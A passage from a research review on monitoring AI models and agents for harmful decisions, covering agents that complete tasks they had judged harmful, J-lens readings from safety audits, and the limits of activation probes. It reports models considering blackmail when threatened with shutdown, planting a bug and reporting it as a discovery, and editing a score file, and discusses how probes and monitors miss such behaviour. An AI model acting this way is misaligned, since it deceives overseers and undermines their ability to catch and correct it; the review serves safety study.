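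Other models also tend to follow what they have written, to varying degrees. Cheng and colleagues asked their four models whether a tool was necessary before letting them act. The action contradicted the written answer in 2% to 20% of arithmetic problems, but in 36% of factual questions for Qwen3-4B. Asking the question also changed whether the model called a tool in 18% to 49% of cases, so the answer did not simply report what the model would have done without being asked.

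Chung-En Sun and colleagues started replies with a sentence such as "I can solve this directly without using a tool" whenever their probe predicted that no tool was needed. Lowering the threshold for inserting this sentence cut Qwen3-1.7B's tool calls from 2,512 to 293. The sentence had little effect on Llama-3.3-70B, whose calls fell only from 2,976 to 2,804 with the same change.

### Agents that would stop a task but carry it out

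Real tasks can put many steps between a judgement and an action. *SEAM* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) uses computer tasks in which each page is harmless by itself but the combination is harmful. In one task, an agent has to book a spa session for a client. The session page lists a hot tub at 40 °C, and the client's record says she is 22 weeks pregnant and should avoid water above 38 °C. A matching safe version changes only one fact, such as the temperature.

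When shown all the relevant pages and asked whether to proceed, models with reasoning turned on answered "stop" for 90% to 97% of the harmful tasks and 9% to 15% of the safe ones. As agents, the same models carried out 18% to 51% of the harmful tasks. They had answered "stop" for 81% to 89% of the harmful tasks they carried out.

Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6.1-sol were exceptions to this pattern. They completed at most 3.6% of the harmful tasks, but some of their configurations also left most of the safe tasks unfinished.

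These agents may not have broken a commitment, because the separate question put all the facts side by side and drew attention to the risk. During the task, the agent saw only the current screen, the two before it, and a text record of its earlier replies and actions. Zhou and colleagues also paused one model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, on the last page before confirmation and asked whether to go ahead. It answered "stop" in 29% to 45% of harmful tasks when the crucial fact was in the record on the booking site, but in only 2% to 14% when it was in an earlier email. Asking reduced harmful confirmations by only 5.3 percentage points without reasoning and 11.5 with reasoning.

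The agents' own reasoning is stronger evidence of a gap between judgement and action. In 81% to 87% of the harmful runs by a later build of the DeepSeek model, the agent noted the conflict in its reasoning at some point before confirming the booking. But the agents did not receive their reasoning from earlier turns, so a conflict noted at the booking form could be missing from the input at the confirmation page. Counting only warnings in the same turn as the confirmation would show how often the model acted against a judgement that was still in its context.

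### What commitment can mean for an agent

Commitment is harder to define for an agent than for a model answering a question. What an agent does later also depends on what its tools return, so its commitment has to be defined relative to a set of possible observations. An agent is committed to an action if it takes that action in nearly every restart, whichever of those observations it receives. For example, it could be committed to making a booking as long as the client's record is unremarkable, but still stop if the record mentions a pregnancy.

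This separates how likely the action is, given what the agent will probably see, from how easily contrary evidence would change the action. A probe applied before the reasoning cannot distinguish the two. For example, an agent can be almost certain to make an ordinary booking and still respond properly to a warning.

The paired tasks give a rough measure of the second property. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash without reasoning completed 99.1% of the safe tasks and 78.0% of the harmful ones, so the dangerous fact changed the outcome in only about a fifth of cases. The later build with reasoning completed 93.0% of the safe tasks and 17.5% of the harmful ones, which means that what it read could still change its course of action. A small difference can also mean that the agent overlooked the fact or failed to connect it with the booking. To distinguish commitment from a missed fact or connection, researchers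 could restart the agent after it has read the fact and state the conflict in its input. If it still confirms the booking in nearly every run, it is committed in the stronger sense.

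## Audits and monitors: what can be detected in practice

Researchers use audits and monitors to look for signs of harmful decisions. In an audit, they study selected transcripts closely, often knowing how each one ends. A monitor has to score every conversation or agent run, and almost all of them are harmless. A signal that helps in an audit can therefore be useless in a monitor.

### J-lens readings in safety audits

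Gurnee and colleagues applied the J-lens, which lists the words an activation makes the model more likely to say, to six scenarios from Anthropic's audits of its production models. In one, Claude Sonnet 4.5 has access to a company's email and reads that an executive is having an affair, then that the same executive plans to shut the model down that day. Before the model had written anything, the J-lens showed "leverage" and "blackmail" at the affair emails, and "threat" and "survival" at the shutdown notice.

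Sonnet 4.5 attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs across six versions of the scenario, so these words did not show a decision to blackmail. An alarm set to "blackmail" would probably have gone off in runs without any blackmail attempt. The readings also included "fake" and "fictional". When the researchers removed the directions for these and about 25 related words, the share of runs in which the model wrote that it was being tested fell from 71% to 3%, and the number with blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13. Recognising the test was evidently one reason for the model's good behaviour, though it still declined to blackmail in 93% of the altered runs.

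In another case, Claude Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug in an operating-system kernel, then decided to plant one and report it as a discovery. "Panic" appeared at the comma where the model changed course. "Fake" appeared at the verb "add", before the model had written any word suggesting deception. "Fake" stayed prominent while the model wavered between planting the bug and making another honest attempt, so it indicated what the model was considering but not when the model had settled on it.

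Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) also describes a third case, in which Opus 4.6 had to improve a system's performance score and edited the score file instead. The word "manipulation" appeared as it typed the false values. In a fourth case, a tool returned a wrong value and the model silently replaced it with the right one. The word "hiding" appeared at the tool call, before the wrong value had come back. Gurnee and colleagues attribute this to the system prompt, which described tool calls as private, so a suspicious word can also come from the instructions.

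These are all selected cases, and the researchers do not report how often the same words appear during ordinary work. They warn that well-practised behaviour can bypass the J-space, so a harmful habit that training has made automatic might not show up in the readings. The lens can also miss a plan whose central idea has no single-token name.

One test compared a normal model with a deliberately misaligned one that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. On 40 ordinary coding prompts, words such as "fake" and "secretly" were common in the misaligned model's readings at the start of a response and almost absent from the normal model's. But the words also appeared when the request contained no test to cheat on, and in an earlier version of the misaligned model that had only been trained on documents about cheating and had not yet been rewarded for it. The signal may therefore identify a model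 with a suspect training history, but it does not show when the model decides to cheat.

Gurnee and colleagues also tested, on a larger scale, a simple score for how strongly "fictional" and "simulation" appear in the lens compared with a hundred unrelated words. A separate tool that describes activations in sentences had flagged 198 of roughly 94,000 turns from audits of Opus 4.6 as showing unspoken awareness of being tested. The score separated these from 594 other turns with an AUROC of 0.853. This figure measures agreement between two ways of reading activations, and either could be wrong. Six of sixteen test suites scored no higher on average than ordinary conversations on Claude.ai.

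The J-lens is better suited to investigation. An automated auditor given J-lens readings did about as well as one given sentence descriptions on four of six transcripts. It did worse on the other two, where the questions required more precise evidence than a list of words could give.

### Activation probes on production traffic

The best-documented probes on production traffic are built to detect misuse by users, not decisions by the model. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a system that guards Claude against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A linear probe scores the conversation at every token Claude writes. If the score passes a threshold, a separate language model also scores the exchange, and the system uses a weighted sum of the two scores to decide whether to refuse.

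The researchers tested the system in a shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5's production traffic in December 2025. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the second stage, and the final refusal rate was 0.05%. That rate includes any requests that deserved refusal, so the false refusal rate was at most 0.05%. It doesn't measure how many harmful requests the system missed. According to Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers*, the whole system adds about 1% to computing costs.

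The researchers averaged the probe's scores over 16 tokens in training and use a moving average in operation, because one token with a spuriously high score could otherwise flag a whole response. Averaging could also hide an all-or-none event that raised the score at only one token. The system relies on harmful content raising the score consistently over many tokens.

Google DeepMind has also put misuse probes into production. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe the underlying research, which focused on detecting prompts that ask for help with cyberattacks, in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. They trained most of their probes only on short prompts and tested them on several other kinds of prompts. The table compares three detectors: a linear probe that averages over the whole prompt; the probe they selected, which takes the highest average over any ten-token window;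 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which reads the prompt as text.

| Type of prompt | Error | Averaging probe | Window probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, ordinary | False alarm | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Short, harmless security question | False alarm | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Long, ordinary | False alarm | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Short attack | Miss | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Long attack | Miss | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
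| Attack over several turns | Miss | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |

The averaging probe missed nearly every long attack because a short harmful request hardly changes the average over hundreds of thousands of tokens. One probe that used only the highest-scoring tokens caught all the long attacks, but it also flagged 82% of the harmless long prompts because long prompts gave it far more chances to find a suspicious token. The window probe is a compromise between the two.

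False alarms also depend heavily on the topic. The window probe flagged harmless security questions about ten times as often as ordinary prompts, so its false-alarm rate would depend on who uses it. Kramár and colleagues tested only inputs and did not examine whether a probe could flag a response partway through.

### Deception probes on unfamiliar cases

Probes for detecting a model's own deception have improved quickly. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on about 163,000 transcripts, half of which contain a statement the model should know is false. They tested the probes on agents secretly instructed to do a side task the user had not asked for. After each tool call, they added the question "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's scores for the replies "Yes" and "No".

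On one set of 14 scenarios, the strongest probe reached an AUROC of 0.987, against 0.977 for the best monitor that read only the agent's visible actions. The gap was wider at a threshold that flagged 1% of harmless steps, where the best probe on a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the side-task steps than a text monitor did. In the plotted example run, the probe's score crossed the threshold at the first step of the side task.

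That crossing shows when the agent began to act, not when it decided to, because its instructions had set the goal from the start. The text monitors were also at a disadvantage because they could not read the agent's system prompt or reasoning. Hollinsworth and colleagues set the thresholds on the same runs they scored and warn that false positives may be a problem in real deployments.

Results are more mixed for lies that come from training. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tested detectors on models prompted to lie and on 13 models they had trained to hide something, such as a belief about the user's gender. For detectors that did not read the model's reasoning, median balanced accuracy was 0.81 to 0.85 on prompted lies and 0.50 to 0.65 on trained ones. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so chance is 0.5.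 They also found a calibration error in an influential earlier probe study. Correcting it cut the share of deceptive responses caught at a 1% false-positive rate from at least 96% to 73.2%.

Hollinsworth and colleagues later tested seven of these trained models and one of their own, and got AUROCs of at least 0.90 on five of the eight and 0.63 on the worst. Their larger and more varied training set may explain much of the improvement, but AUROC and balanced accuracy are not directly comparable. AUROC measures only ranking, while balanced accuracy also depends on a threshold that may not suit a new model. Hollinsworth and colleagues also kept only the lies that a monitor could confirm from the model's written reasoning, which may have excluded subtler ones.

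A monitor can miss a goal that is not always active. Researchers trained a model to promote a fictional cloud company to business customers and to deny doing so. A probe caught 94% of its denials to business users at a 2% false-positive rate. When the system prompt described the user as a free customer, the model behaved normally and the probe flagged only 2% of the same denials. Testing a model in one setting may therefore fail to reveal a goal that is active only in another.

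A probe can fail on new inputs even when the information it was meant to detect is still in the activations. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) studied a model that had been rewarded for false answers. Probes trained only on honest contexts had AUROCs near zero, which means they ranked true and false almost exactly in reverse, because they had learned a pattern that reversed when the model lied. Probes trained on a mixture of honest and deceptive contexts reached an AUROC of 1.000.

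In other cases, only the threshold is wrong. *SpecGuard* (2026) describes a detector for hidden triggers that uses token acceptance rates instead of activations. On new kinds of text, it still separated triggered inputs from clean ones, but the normal range of scores shifted, so a threshold set on one kind of text could produce far too many alarms on another.

One general deception probe may also be too broad. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reports that a single universal probe improved AUROC by 0.032, while choosing the best probe for each type of deception after the fact improved it by 0.108. A monitor can achieve the larger gain only if its designers know which type of deception to expect.

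### False alarms when bad runs are rare

Suppose that 100 of a million agent runs go wrong, and a detector catches 95% of the bad runs but wrongly flags 1% of the good ones. It flags 95 bad runs and 9,999 good ones, so less than 1% of the flagged runs are bad.

The table applies the same calculation to other detectors.

| Detector | Bad runs caught | False alarms | False alarms per true one |
|---|---|---|---|
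| Catches 95%, wrongly flags 1% | 95 | 9,999 | 105 |
| Catches 95%, wrongly flags 0.01% | 95 | 100 | 1 |
| Catches 18.9%, wrongly flags 1% | 19 | 9,999 | 529 |
| Two independent stages, each 95% and 1% | 90 | 100 | 1 |
| Flags every run in which the model commits | 100 | 999,900 | 9,999 |

The third row uses a result from *AgentDecept* (2026), whose probe for false statements had an AUROC of 0.979 but caught only 18.9% of deceptive runs when the threshold allowed 1% false alarms on neutral turns. AUROC averages over all thresholds, including many that would flag far too much to be practical. The probe also read the activations of a GLM model replaying Gemini's runs, so it could detect deception only from what the text conveyed to another model.

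The fourth row shows why deployed systems use two stages. The second stage examines only about 10,000 runs and removes 99% of the false alarms. The full reduction is possible only if the two stages make unrelated mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues found that the scores of a probe and a text classifier agreed less closely than those of two text classifiers, which favours pairing a probe with a text classifier.

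In the last row, commitment itself triggers the alarm. Nearly every run commits to some outcome, whether a correct sum or a planted bug, so commitment does not separate bad runs from good ones. It can only help choose when to apply a detector that can tell them apart.

A 1% false-alarm rate also means different things per step and per run. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of steps, and a harmless run has 50 steps with independent errors, the chance of at least one false alarm in the run is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. To keep the rate at 1% per run, the detector could wrongly flag only about 0.02% of steps. Errors in neighbouring steps are usually related, so the true increase would be smaller, but a per-step or per-token rate still can't be used as a per-run rate. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) therefore requires a monitor's evaluation to define what counts as a single alarm.

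A monitor can also score well by recognising risky situations instead of bad decisions. *The Window Is in the Reasoning* (2026), a study of agents that encounter malicious instructions in the material they read, recommends running the agent several times from the same state. If the agent obeys the instructions in half of those runs, a useful monitor should separate that half from the rest. A monitor that gives all the runs the same score has detected the malicious instructions but not the agent's choice.

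### What each signal could tell a monitor

The signals in the table differ in whether they indicate the content of a decision or only that the model has made one.

| Signal | What triggers it | How early | Cost | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spike size | Start of text, some punctuation | First token | Very low | Nothing about the decision |
| Sink strength | Lack of relevant tokens, text structure | After the answer, in the existing detector | Low to moderate | At most, that an answer may be false |
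| Distance to a basin edge | An activation near another stable region | Any token, in principle | High | Which alternative is close, if its direction is known |
| Commitment probe | An answer becoming fixed | Usually at or after that point | Very low | That the model has settled, but usually not on what |
| J-lens words | Concepts the model is disposed to mention | Sometimes before any output | Low | What it is considering, but not whether it has decided |
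| Tool-call probe | Tendency to call a tool | Sometimes before the reasoning | Very low | Which of two actions is likely |

A monitor cannot use spike size or sink strength to detect a decision as the model makes it. Spike size hardly varies with the question, and the detector that Binkowski and colleagues built on attention scores needs the finished answer.

The distance from an activation to a basin edge could in principle show which outcome the model tends toward and how strongly. Measuring it takes a lot of compute, because the activation has to be moved in many small steps and the later layers run again after each one. The basin experiments also covered only a few kinds of behaviour, such as refusal and choice of language. To build a monitor for fraud or sabotage, developers would need to know the relevant direction in advance, and the behaviour may not correspond to a single direction.

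Commitment probes and J-lens words have complementary weaknesses. The boundary probes of Scalena and colleagues do not identify the final guess, and they often fire late. Other probes can identify an answer, but only from a fixed list such as A to D. The J-lens needs no such list, but it can show "blackmail" in a model that goes on to refuse. Counting a J-lens word only if it is still prominent when a probe detects commitment might reduce such false alarms. This combination was not tested in either the blackmail case or the planted-bug case.

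Tool-call probes come closest to showing what the model will do. However, a prediction that the model will send an email is rarely worrying by itself, and the monitor also needs the email's contents. The action is often visible in the text anyway. *Linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking* makes a similar point about cheating when a program can confirm it from the output.

The clearest advantage of probes is that they take little time and computation. *MCAIR* (2026) measured 0.12 to 0.18 milliseconds to score an agent's activations with a probe, compared with one to three seconds for a language model to judge the run. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe reading every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running even a separate 4-billion-parameter model would take about 8 billion.

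### Checking at commitment or at every token

A monitor could wait until the model seems to have settled on an option, then check that option. The main argument for waiting is that each extra check is another chance for a false alarm. In the 50-step example, a single check at that point would wrongly flag 1% of harmless runs, compared with 39% when every step is checked. It would also ignore options that the model considered and rejected, such as blackmail in the Sonnet 4.5 runs.

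Waiting also makes a slow but careful check practical. *The cognitive companion* (2026) describes a monitor in which the agent's own model assesses its recent steps at regular intervals. Checking every two steps added 10% to 12% in computing overhead. One well-timed check per run would add much less.

However, a monitor that scores every token can also reduce false alarms by raising its threshold or by requiring a high score over several tokens. Either change will make it miss some bad runs, but it can still use evidence from the whole run. Checking only at commitment is better if that moment contains most of the useful evidence and the rest of the run is mainly noise. None of the probe evaluations above compares the two schedules on the same runs with the same number of false alarms.

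Probes use so little compute that skipping tokens saves very little. The second stage uses much more, and deployed systems start it when the content looks suspicious, not when the model commits. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao, 2026) likewise looks for signs of cheating while the model is still writing.

A commitment trigger adds another way for the monitor to fail. If the trigger fires in time in 80% of bad runs, and the check then catches 95% of those, the monitor catches only 76% overall. The right moment to check also differs between models. *The Window Is in the Reasoning* found that after an agent had read malicious instructions, it was still uncertain whether the agent would follow them. The first 30% of the reasoning resolved only about a third of that uncertainty, so a check at that point would often come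 before the agent had decided. An agent can also change course each time a tool returns something new, so one check per run may not be enough.

Some of these problems disappear if the check can wait until the run is over. Researchers can then locate the commitment boundary by truncation. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes real-time classifiers on released models and offline monitoring of most internal use of its frontier models as agents. Offline checks can find a pattern of bad behaviour, but they come too late to stop the actions that revealed it.

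Commitment triggers are hardest to justify when the model has no sharp point of commitment. Macar and colleagues traced how a hidden hint affected a model's reasoning and found that the hinted answer usually became more likely gradually. A trigger that fires only on a large jump in likelihood would never fire on such a run, and one that selects the largest jump would land on an almost arbitrary sentence.

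A monitor that scores every token can still miss a risk that builds gradually. Suppose each sentence adds 0.1 to the log-odds that a run will end badly, and the alarm goes off at 2. A moving average of these additions stays at 0.1 and never triggers the alarm, while a running total reaches 2 after 20 sentences. But a running total also accumulates small errors, so a long harmless run could trigger it too.

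A more dependable time to check an agent carefully is just before a tool call that cannot be undone, such as a payment or a deletion. The program that runs the tools can detect that moment exactly and hold the call until the check is complete, whether the model reached its decision in one sentence or gradually over the whole run.
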